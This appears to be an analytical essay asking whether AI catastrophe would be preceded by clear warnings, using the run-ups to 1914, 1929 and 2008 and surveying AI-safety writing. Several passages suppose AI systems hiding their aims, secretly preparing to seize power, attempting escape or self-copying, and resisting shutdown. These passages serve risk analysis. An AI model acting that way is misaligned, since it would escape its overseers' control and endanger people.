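# What people noticed and ignored before 1914, 1929 and 2008, as evidence about warning signs of AI catastrophe

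## What a warning shot is, and how historians study what people expected

In discussions of AI safety, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, smaller than the catastrophe people fear, that could prompt them to prevent the larger one. The term comes from a debate about whether advanced AI systems could escape human control and threaten humanity. Warnings from inside the industry revived that debate in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). Many people expect that if AI were heading for such a catastrophe, smaller and unmistakable failures would come first, and governments and companies would then act. Others doubt that such failures would come first, that they would be unmistakable, and that governments and companies would act on them.

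No AI catastrophe has happened, so we have to check the expectation against how people behaved before other disasters. Statesmen, generals, bankers and investors had strong reasons to look ahead before the First World War, the stock market crash of 1929 and the financial crisis of 2008, and they left records of what they saw.

### Signs, shots and alarms

In an apartment block with bad wiring, flickering lights and a scorched socket are warning signs, meaning evidence available beforehand that a disaster has become more likely, whether or not anyone notices it. If a small fire then starts in a kitchen and the tenant smothers it with a blanket, that fire is a warning shot. The bell in the corridor is a fire alarm, which differs from both and may ring when nothing is burning.

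Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave "fire alarm" its special meaning in this field. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that an alarm works by creating common knowledge rather than by giving people evidence of a fire. Everyone hears the bell and knows that the others hear it, so anyone can walk out without looking foolish. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than the bell, which usually turns out to be a false alarm.

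Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

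An AI fire alarm in this sense need not involve any harm. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the example of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Such agreement is hard to reach. People proposed chess, Go and driving cars as markers, but after AI systems reached them, people still did not generally agree that human-level AI was close.

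Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference page for the effective altruism community, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about even worse ones, but notes that some writers use all three terms as synonyms. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano and separates a broad sense from a narrow one. If developers caught an AI system trying to break out of its safeguards before it did any damage, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense, because the narrow sense requires something like mass death. The same page gives the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example from another field, since it changed how Americans saw nuclear risk, though it would not qualify under EA Forum's definition. Someone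 who forecasts that "there will be warning shots" could therefore be predicting as little as a failed escape attempt or something like mass death, depending on the definition.

### Four stages

Before a signal can prevent harm it has to pass four stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail in the apartment block |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Evidence of the danger exists before the disaster | The wiring gives out with no flicker, smell or mark |
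| Noticed | Someone who could respond perceives the evidence | A wardrobe hides the scorched socket |
| Believed | That person takes it as a sign of danger | The tenant sees the mark and blames a cheap kettle |
| Acted on | Someone does enough about it, soon enough | The landlord agrees that the wiring is dangerous and puts off the repair until spring |

After a disaster, people often say that the warnings were ignored. This can describe a failure at any of the last three stages, but not at the first, where nobody ignored anything. The tenant who never moved the wardrobe, the tenant who blamed the kettle and the landlord who waited all ignored the socket, in some sense. But inspections would have helped only the first tenant, and the landlord already had all the information he needed. "Discounted" is the useful word for signals that people noticed but gave little weight, in judgement or in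 action.

Outside observers have the most trouble telling whether people doubted a warning or believed it and still failed to act. Latané and Darley's students plainly noticed the smoke, but it is unclear whether they doubted that it meant fire. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position attribute their hesitation to doubt about the fire when they are actually afraid of looking foolish. He points out that people leave a building when they hear a fire bell, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. One reader of his essay objected that schools drill children to respond to bells, so people may leave out of habit. On either account, the students did not lack evidence, and more smoke would not have made them act.

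*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, divides the path from event to response into finer steps, most of which fit the four stages. The event has to occur early enough to leave time for a response (available). It has to be vivid and sudden, since people get used to gradual change (noticed). It has to surprise them, and they have to attribute it to AI (believed). Finally, it has to turn them against further AI development, and a workable policy has to be ready (acted on). In this report, a response counts as action only if it makes the feared disaster less likely. A general who watches AI win a battle may well notice its power, believe in it, and respond by ordering more AI. Similarly, a cyberattack carried out with AI may lead mainly to spending on AI for defence.

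A warning shot also has to come before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. That point may come before any visible harm. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, describes people who are content and do not realize that they have already passed it.

### Three crises in outline

The First World War lasted from the summer of 1914 to November 1918. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and by 4 August Russia, Germany, France and Britain were also at war. About 10 million soldiers died, according to *War Losses* (Prost, 2014); earlier estimates ran from 9.2 to 9.5 million. Prost considers the civilian toll impossible to calculate precisely.

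The crash of 1929 ended a long boom on the New York Stock Exchange. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, rose from 63 in August 1921 to 381 in September 1929. It fell by nearly 13 percent on 28 October and by nearly 12 percent the next day. Richardson, Komai and colleagues, in *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, follow it down to 41 in July 1932, a loss of 89 percent, and note that it did not regain its old peak until November 1954. The crash came early in the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1933 American output fell by 29 percent and some 7,000 banks failed, nearly a third of the total, and unemployment reached 25 percent, by the figures in the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?*

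The crisis of 2008 started in American housing. Average home prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, while lenders gave mortgages to people with poor credit ("subprime" borrowers) and repackaged the loans as securities for investors. When prices fell, nobody could be sure who held the losses. Weinberg, in *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, dates the first strains in certain financial markets to August 2007. The investment bank Bear Stearns needed a rescue in the spring of 2008. In September its larger rival Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the next day the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, moved to support the insurer AIG. American output fell by 4.3 percent, the largest drop since the Second World War, and unemployment peaked at 10 percent. Rich, in *The Great Recession*, puts the fall in home prices at about 30 percent and the loss in household wealth at about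 $14 trillion. Weinberg, using a different index and different dates, puts the fall in home prices at just over a fifth.

### Recovering what people expected

Each of these outlines works backwards from the disaster to its causes, but the people involved did not know how events would end. *The Pre-1914 Period* (Jones and Weinrich, 2013), which introduces a collection of studies of how Europeans imagined future wars, points out that nobody in 1910 knew they were living in a "pre-war" period, since the label became possible only in 1914. Jones and Weinrich want historians to write what John Horne calls a "history of the future in the past". That means reconstructing what people at the time expected and then using those expectations to explain their decisions.

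Two later pictures of the years before 1914 obscure what people expected at the time. One shows a golden age that war ended without warning. The other shows an incubator of war, in which each diplomatic crisis pointed towards the conflict. Jones and Weinrich trace both to the needs of the people who came after. The bereaved wanted a measure of what they had lost, and a generation afraid of a second war wanted causes it could identify and treat. The golden age picture hides the unease that people did feel, while the incubator picture turns every rumour into a warning they should have heeded. Hindsight bias reinforces the second error, since psychologists have found that people judge an outcome as having been more foreseeable once they know it.

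The remedy is evidence from before the event, and each kind has its own defects.

Private letters and internal memoranda are often the frankest sources. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had long advocated preventive war. At the height of the July crisis, he wrote in a personal letter that the coming fight would be hopeless but that his country had to wage it for the sake of its honour. He would not have said so in a public speech. But the letter records only one man's mood at one moment, and archives hold far more papers from chiefs of staff than from conscripts. Official letters require care about the writer's reasons. In February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board wrote to its regional banks, objecting to the use of their credit for speculation in shares. According to Richardson and colleagues, the Board objected because speculation drew resources away from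 commerce and industry. A person could believe that without expecting prices to collapse, so the letter alone does not show that the Board foresaw the crash.

Newspapers and books show what information was available to a wide public, and when. Horne found that ordinary readers of the European press could have built up an accurate picture of trench warfare from reports of the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, though this doesn't show that they did. Professional observers of the same wars tended to interpret them to fit what they already believed. They took successful attacks as proof that the offensive was superior, and blamed failed ones on the troops' lack of offensive spirit. A book's later fame can also mislead historians about what people thought when it was published. Friedrich von Bernhardi's *Germany and the Next War* (1912) long served as proof that the German public wanted war, but it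 was British wartime propaganda that made the book notorious. At the end of 1912 its publisher had called it practically unsellable. The historian Gerd Krumeich rightly cautions that a book with few buyers may still have reached the readers who mattered.

Preparations are also evidence of what people expected, because people do not usually spend time and money preparing for an event they consider impossible. From 1905 British and French officers worked on a shared interpreter policy in case their armies had to fight side by side, and after 1911 they began to recruit and prepare interpreters. The French army's great annual manoeuvres are much weaker evidence, because the army staged them largely as a show for the public, and many officers knew that they did little to prepare anyone for war.

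Asset prices are the closest thing to a continuous record of expectations. They reflect what people staked money on each day, before they knew the outcome. In 1929 many Americans bought shares by paying 10 percent of the price in cash and borrowing the rest, so a 10 percent fall would wipe out their stake. These buyers acted as if they did not expect a crash before they could sell, whatever they said about the market.

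Prices are hard to interpret because a single number combines several risks. Suppose a government's bonds lose 1 percent of their value during a diplomatic crisis. Investors may see a 2 percent chance of a war that would halve the bonds' value (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01), or a 10 percent chance of a smaller upset that would reduce it by a tenth (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Or they may expect higher interest rates and not be thinking about war at all. A calm market can therefore be consistent with real worry about an unlikely disaster, and a price alone will seldom show which disaster investors had in mind.

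Surveys avoid this difficulty by asking people directly. But modern opinion polling dates from the 1930s, too late for two of the three crises, and answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI researchers were surveyed in 2016, the typical forecast for machines that could do all human work was 44 years on one wording and 121 years on another. Minutes and transcripts of meetings show people reasoning with each other, including where they disagree. But participants tailor what they say to their colleagues, and a secretary decides what goes into the minutes. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, so its officials in 2008 are much easier to study than the diplomats of 1914.

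Memoirs are the most readable of these sources but the least reliable about who foresaw what. The writer already knows which worries came true and often has a reputation to defend. A memoir can point a historian to a meeting or a letter, but a claim to have foreseen the event needs support from a document dated before it.

Jones and Weinrich conclude, from the better kinds of evidence, that Europeans before 1914 thought a great war might happen but, after the long peace since 1871, did not think it particularly probable. They make this claim about people in general, but the studies they introduce deal mostly with officers, planners, writers and the press, so it is better supported for those groups than for farmers or factory workers.

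Their other main finding concerns the kind of war people imagined. Some officers in Britain and France, mainly younger ones, had studied recent conflicts and understood fairly well what modern firepower would do to attacking infantry. Their analysis clashed with the army's ideal of the brave soldier and did not change the plans, though their superiors did not reject it on technical grounds. In terms of the four stages, the signal was available and noticed, but it stopped somewhere between belief and action. By Prost's count, 310,000 French soldiers were killed in the first four months of the war, nearly twice as many as in the ten months of the battle of Verdun.

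## The case that AI will give clear warnings first

People who expect AI to give clear warnings before a catastrophe usually reason in four steps. AI systems will improve fairly continuously, although much faster at some tasks than at others. Systems too weak or too clumsy to cause a catastrophe will therefore misbehave before stronger systems can cause one. Companies and public offices will run many copies of these systems, so a lot of people will see the failures. Once people have seen real harm, voters will demand a response and governments will provide one.

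These steps can support three conclusions of increasing strength. The weakest is that some harmful incident will occur before a catastrophe. The second adds that people will recognize the incident as evidence about catastrophe, rather than see it as a faulty product or an ordinary crime. The strongest adds that the incident will change policy while there is still time. In the apartment block, the tenants recognize a small kitchen fire as a warning if they connect it with the wiring, and policy changes in time if the landlord rewires the building before the next fire. The weakest conclusion requires only that a signal be available. The second also requires people to notice the signal and believe it, and the strongest requires them to act on it.

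### Gradual progress

A slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) applied this observation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work as well as people can. Christiano argued that before anyone builds AGI, a slightly less capable system will already have transformed the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as AGI would bring. People in the field call the passage from useful AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI the "takeoff". Christiano expected a slow takeoff, with continuous acceleration instead of a sudden breakthrough within one small group.

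Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still fast, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), roughly six times the recent rate. People would live through several years of obviously extraordinary change before the most extreme stage began.

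Christiano told Filan (2021), who hosts an AI safety podcast, that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He reasoned that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability halves in something like a year. This matters little while AI does little of the world's work, but once AI systems can replace human workers, running twice as many is more like doubling the workforce. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of a gap of only one month. Even Christiano's forecast gives governments little time, since a legislature that needed two years to pass a law would use up most of a three-year gap.

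Christiano has also become less confident that takeoff will be slow. Astral Codex Ten reported that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* wrote that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff, on the same definition, at 40 percent. That report is second-hand. Even if it is accurate, the chance of warnings may not have fallen as much, because two years of very rapid growth would fail the four-year test but still leave time for incidents.

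Gradual progress would give no warning if AI systems could hide their abilities. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argues that this is unlikely. Developers repeatedly adjust an AI system towards whatever scores well, and they reward impressive work, so training should weed out systems that hold back. By the time an AI system can design molecular machinery, people should already have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect few surprises about what AI systems can do. It is less reassuring about what they are trying to do, since a system could display all its abilities while hiding its aims.

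Developers could also learn as they go. Yudkowsky stresses that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, where alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its makers want. Christiano agrees, but thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that safety methods only have to carry over from one model to the next, because developers can adapt them at each step. Methods that worked on GPT-3, a model from 2020, do not have to work on a far stronger successor.

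AI companies have a practical interest in this argument. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for starting the transition to AGI soon and letting it happen gradually, and finds that case stronger than many people in AI safety seem to assume. It adds that if the case is wrong, it may be very important to convince people at OpenAI of that.

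### Attacks that fail

If AI progress is gradual, a dangerous system could attack too early and fail, which would be a warning. Each system would have to judge for itself when it could win, and the most overconfident one would attack first. There would be no such warning if every dangerous system waited until it could win.

Suppose that a thousand AI systems secretly intend to seize power, and that each would need ten years to prepare properly. Each estimates this time for itself. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. The system with the lowest estimate would attack first, typically after about three and a half years. It would have made about a third of the preparations it needed, and would probably fail. With ten systems, the first attack would typically come after about seven years, and with three,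 after a little more than eight.

This result depends on the systems making separate mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all arrive at the same estimate, and would then count as one system. The result also depends on the pace of progress. If developers release a much more capable system while the early, overconfident ones are still preparing, the more capable one may strike first.

Even a cautious system might act before it was almost certain of winning, because while it waited, developers might discover its plan or a stronger system with different goals might appear. Companies also retrain and replace their models frequently, so a system trying to preserve its goals might have to act early or not at all. Older arguments that AI would give no warning often imagined instead a single system that could plan for years. Uneven abilities make a bungled attempt more likely, since a system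 that writes software better than any person may badly misjudge how a bank or an army will react.

Early failures could come from crime or accidents rather than a rebellious AI. Many more people want to rob a bank or seize a company than to rule the world, and those goals are easier, so criminals with AI should attempt them first. A well-meaning system could also cause great damage by mistake, such as by sending a dangerous virus sample to the wrong laboratory. These incidents would be weaker evidence about a loss of human control than a deliberate attack by an AI system, and people could reasonably respond with better policing or better sample labels.

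### Many copies in wide use

Rare failures are more likely to appear when many copies of a system are running. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of serious misbehaviour in a year, a laboratory running a hundred copies would almost certainly never see it. Ten million copies in daily use would produce about ten cases a year. Many of these would happen in front of customers, patients or employees, so the developer would find it hard to hide them.

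Christiano describes a world of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). Occasionally an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or an automated law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. He expects people to understand in general terms why this happens. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly says that in a slow takeoff everything will be "really weird" before there is any real danger of extinction. It argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but not unambiguously safer.

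Christiano also warns that if people deal well with small failures as they appear, they may never see medium-sized ones. Fixing the small failures would then prevent the events that might have alarmed the public, while the underlying danger continued to grow.

### Slow adoption

Another version of the argument relies on people adopting AI slowly, however fast it improves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so its effects could still be enormous. In fields where mistakes can kill, adoption has lagged decades behind invention. After a model passes a medical exam, a hospital may first try it in one department, where mistakes affect few patients and doctors can correct them before other departments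 follow. On this account, harm need not rise suddenly even if AI's abilities do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the main claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part. They think resilience, roughly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected of these defences and must become central.

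They think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, so they don't forecast that today's governments will respond well. Their new research organization, STABL, plans to test claims that AI can automate AI research, partly to get early warnings of its effects rather than simply wait for accidents to provide the evidence. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced.

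Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect time for learning in hospitals, courts and power stations. It is a much weaker reason when a system misbehaves inside the company that built it, because AI developers adopt their own tools quickly. Researchers also disagree about what a good response to a warning would be. If an AI-assisted cyberattack led a country to strengthen its power grid, Kapoor and colleagues could count that as the adaptation they recommend, but *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* treats a turn to resilience as one way a warning can fail to restrain AI development. Whether such a warning succeeded depends on whether resilience could protect anyone from the larger disaster.

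### From visible harm to policy

Other fields offer some evidence that visible harm leads to new policy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and changed airport security around the world. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 killed far fewer people at the time, but it turned many Europeans against nuclear power. People who expect clear warnings argue that an AI system that deliberately killed people might frighten the public at least as much, and that after a second and a third attack, each more capable than the last, governments would find it very hard to carry on as before. The examples show that governments can respond forcefully to a shock, but they are weaker evidence that the response will make a larger disaster less likely.

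Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, expects visible failures but doubts that people will recognize how much danger they indicate. In *What failure looks like*, he argues that people may not manage a response until they get a clear warning shot, because it is hard to work out how much risk the failures add up to and prevention may be expensive. In 2022 he wrote that there might be no fire alarm, and that a strong consensus about the danger was unlikely before AI systems already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year.

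He is just as doubtful about policy. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that even if people agreed about the risk, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. He called it wishful thinking to read stories of doom and say "we wouldn't let that happen". In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

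In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AI developers commit in advance to having certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model. A test result can trigger the commitment before anyone is hurt. The proposal depends on evidence being available in time, but not on frightened politicians inventing a good policy in the middle of a crisis.

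### What this implies about 1914, 1929 and 2008

These writers made arguments about training and copies that apply only to AI, not to the First World War or the Great Depression. But anyone who expects an AI incident to alarm people and change what they do is also relying on a general belief about how people respond to danger, and we can check that belief against earlier crises.

The cautious conclusion implies that smaller, similar failures came before each disaster. That test is too easy to pass, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find an earlier event that resembles it.

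A harder test is whether people recognized the signs at the time. If danger signs are as clear as the argument supposes, well-informed people should have seen these crises coming. Letters, minutes and forecasts from before each disaster should show diplomats expecting a general war and bankers expecting a collapse, with their number growing as the signs accumulated. Lenders should also have charged more to governments that were likely to fight, and investors should have cut their borrowing before share prices fell. Finally, those who were worried should have had the right danger in mind, and the Federal Reserve Board's letter of February 1929 does not establish that the Board did.

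If the boldest conclusion is right, people should have changed what they were doing after the first failures, while there was still time. Thirteen months passed between the first market strains of August 2007 and the Lehman bankruptcy, long enough for banks to raise capital and for regulators to prepare for the failure of a large firm. After the crash of October 1929, American officials had more than three years before the banking system reached its worst point in early 1933. Governments had only a month in the July crisis of 1914, so a fairer test is what they learned from the Balkan Wars and the diplomatic crises of the preceding years.

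All three episodes ended in disaster, so we know before examining the evidence that no warning led to enough action in time. The evidence can show at what stage the warnings failed. If informed people were as surprised as everyone else, the signs were unclear or people misread them. But clearer signs would not have been enough if informed people expected the disaster and carried on anyway.

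## The case that warnings will be unclear or unused

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that AI systems would seem fine until one escaped control, with no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that this assumption looks weaker now that developers keep changing their models and the models are good at some tasks and bad at others. But people may see a warning and still fail to use it. Sceptics give four reasons: no event will make it socially safe to act, observers can explain away any incident that does little damage, governments often respond to shocks with the wrong measures, and competitors may press on even when frightened.

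### No bell will ring

Yudkowsky claims that there will never be a moment before AGI exists when everyone knows that it is close and knows that everyone else knows. He uses Latané and Darley's smoke experiment to explain why this matters. The experimenters sent white smoke through a vent into the room where students were working, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Students working alone responded 75 percent of the time. If students in groups of three had decided independently, at least one would have responded in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98), but someone responded in only three groups in eight.

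Yudkowsky attributes the gap to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so they all see calm people and conclude that there is no emergency.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives several reasons why no AI achievement could break this deadlock as a fire bell does. People do not know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence, and anyone can say that the next achievement did not require much either.

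Experts are also poor judges of how close a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Most members of a panel of prominent AI researchers once agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

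These examples show that experts can miss a breakthrough they are about to make themselves. Yudkowsky picked them, so they don't show how often this happens. They are also about predicting when an invention will arrive, whereas a warning shot is usually an alarming event. People could respond to an AI system that killed someone without agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says, since people often ignore them. *Beyond fire alarms* describes an experiment in which participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang, often assuming that someone would lead them outside if it mattered. Grace agrees that people tend to be less cautious about risks when others are watching, but thinks fear of looking scared is only part of the reason. On this view, the lack of an AI fire alarm is not especially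 important.

People have also acted on a feared danger without any alarm. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. Colleagues who feared the bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. In 1974 biologists adopted a voluntary moratorium on such research, though *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts it among the moratoriums that were soon lifted. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would find it much harder to stop than Berg did.

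Later research on bystanders weakens the analogy with the smoke-filled room. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis which found that the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even encourage them. In security camera footage of public violence from three countries, someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports more cautiously that other bystanders matter less when people perceive a situation as dangerous. Someone watching a fight can see the danger, but the students in the experiment could not be sure that the smoke meant fire. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for ambiguous signs, and much weaker for an AI disaster with an obvious cause and many deaths.

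### The same event as a warning and as a bug

The essayist Gwern objects that calling an incident a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. He was responding to the strange and threatening messages that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent to users in 2023. One person may see such an incident as a warning, while another sees a minor bug that the developer can easily patch. By definition, a warning shot does no terrible harm, or people would call it a disaster. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to respond to any particular incident, because they will decide for themselves which incidents count.

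Two people can disagree in this way without either being irrational. Suppose two engineers each see a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims, and then catch it trying to copy itself to another computer. One thinks a dangerous model is nine times as likely to do this as a harmless one, so her odds move from 9 to 1 against to even, or 50 percent. The other thinks a harmless model is just as likely to do it, in imitation of science fiction, and stays at 10 percent. The incident alone doesn't show which of them is right about how often harmless models do this.

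Early attempts by AI at deception or escape will probably also be clumsy. Gwern compares them to a small child's threats, which adults find funny because the child cannot carry them out. Adults laugh partly because they expect the child to grow into a decent adult, and nobody has the same grounds to expect AI to turn out well. Each time an incident passes without harm, those involved may conclude that the danger was exaggerated and take a little more risk. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a trail of such incidents, and they call this pattern the normalization of deviance.

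Early false alarms can lead people to ignore later warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern first, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others rightly dismiss the concern, then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient.

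The obvious remedy is to decide beforehand what would count as an adequate warning. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* includes a reply that proposes a standard. Under that standard, an AI system that clearly subverted security measures, in a way that only an escape attempt could explain, would be an adequate warning. A system that sometimes wrote insecure code, or discussed escape plans after a user pressed it to, would not. Researchers could also test how often apparently harmless models try to copy themselves, which would give the two engineers evidence to argue from instead of intuition.

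This largely answers the charge of circularity, at least for people who commit in advance and keep their word. It is a weaker answer for politicians and voters who never made such a commitment. Gwern's argument also applies best to near misses. If an AI system killed a thousand people, observers could hardly dismiss the event as harmless, though they could still dispute its cause.

### Confused responses to real harm

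Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks even mass deaths might not convince anyone. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimize cost and suffering. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some commentators are debating whether the patients should have been on life support.

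Elmore compares beliefs to a row of dominoes, which a shock can topple only if someone has already set them up. ChatGPT had this effect on her because she knew enough linguistics to find a fluent computer astonishing, and within months she had left her job to campaign for a pause in AI development. Most other people who were just as surprised did not. She concludes that campaigners should explain the danger now, because the public's response to a disaster will depend on what people already understand. Her critics on the EA Forum accepted most of this but said she had understated the opportunity. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events" that suddenly draw attention to a problem, and campaigners can prepare for them.

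Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats COVID-19 as a practice run that governments failed. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he recalls advising people in 2021 to push for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because few researchers do such work, public money often pays for it, and the pandemic had just killed millions of people. Yet he judged that campaigners had achieved almost nothing.

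Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" would explain this. A country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a competent country would have fixed the problem earlier. Soares's example is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, and so governments did not ignore a proven cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the book's supplement, also notes that by 2025 the American government seemed inclined to stop funding the research, though other countries had done little to coordinate.

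Governments can also respond forcefully but against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some American officials already wanted to remove. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes how a disaster caused by an AI system too weak to defeat humanity could persuade people that they need a stronger one. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a biological weapon, developers could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, they could say that a more intelligent one would have detected the trick.

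Engineers may not know what to fix either. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. AI developers cannot inspect a model's reasoning in that much detail, so they usually retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

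The best reply to this pessimism is *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, a 2022 post by the LessWrong user lc. The post contrasts COVID-19 with the Three Mile Island accident, which had no confirmed deaths but, in lc's account, led to rules so strict that new American nuclear plants stopped making economic sense. After the accident, people could blame the nuclear industry, which had told the public that a meltdown could not happen. Large technology companies would be just as easy to blame. Commenters on Soares's post added cases in which governments acted sensibly before the worst had happened, including computer repairs before the year 2000 and the American programme that helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons.

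Rob Bensinger, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered lc that a disaster could either speed up AI development or slow it down. He doubted that a disaster could make a civilization that was badly failing at alignment handle it reasonably. His standard is much higher than lc's. An AI disaster could produce the severe regulation lc expects, but that regulation could still miss the most dangerous research. One commenter pointed out that protests and rules after nuclear accidents had restricted power stations far more than weapons.

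### Eight criteria and an attack on infrastructure

The 2026 LessWrong framework for predicting whether a warning shot will succeed combines many of these doubts in eight criteria. In this framework, a warning shot succeeds if it leads people to restrain the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all humans. The table applies the criteria to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down a service such as electricity or fuel.

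| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Plausible, since similar attacks have happened without AI |
| Timely | People still have time to prevent the catastrophe | Plausible, since capable tools already exist |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens within a short period | Doubtful, if attacks grow worse gradually |
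| Unexpected | It contradicts what observers believed | Doubtful, since experts and films have predicted it for years |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Probable, though they may blame the attacker more |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, since defenders will want AI too |
| Response availability | A workable policy and people to promote it are ready | Depends on preparation, so the framework does not grade it |

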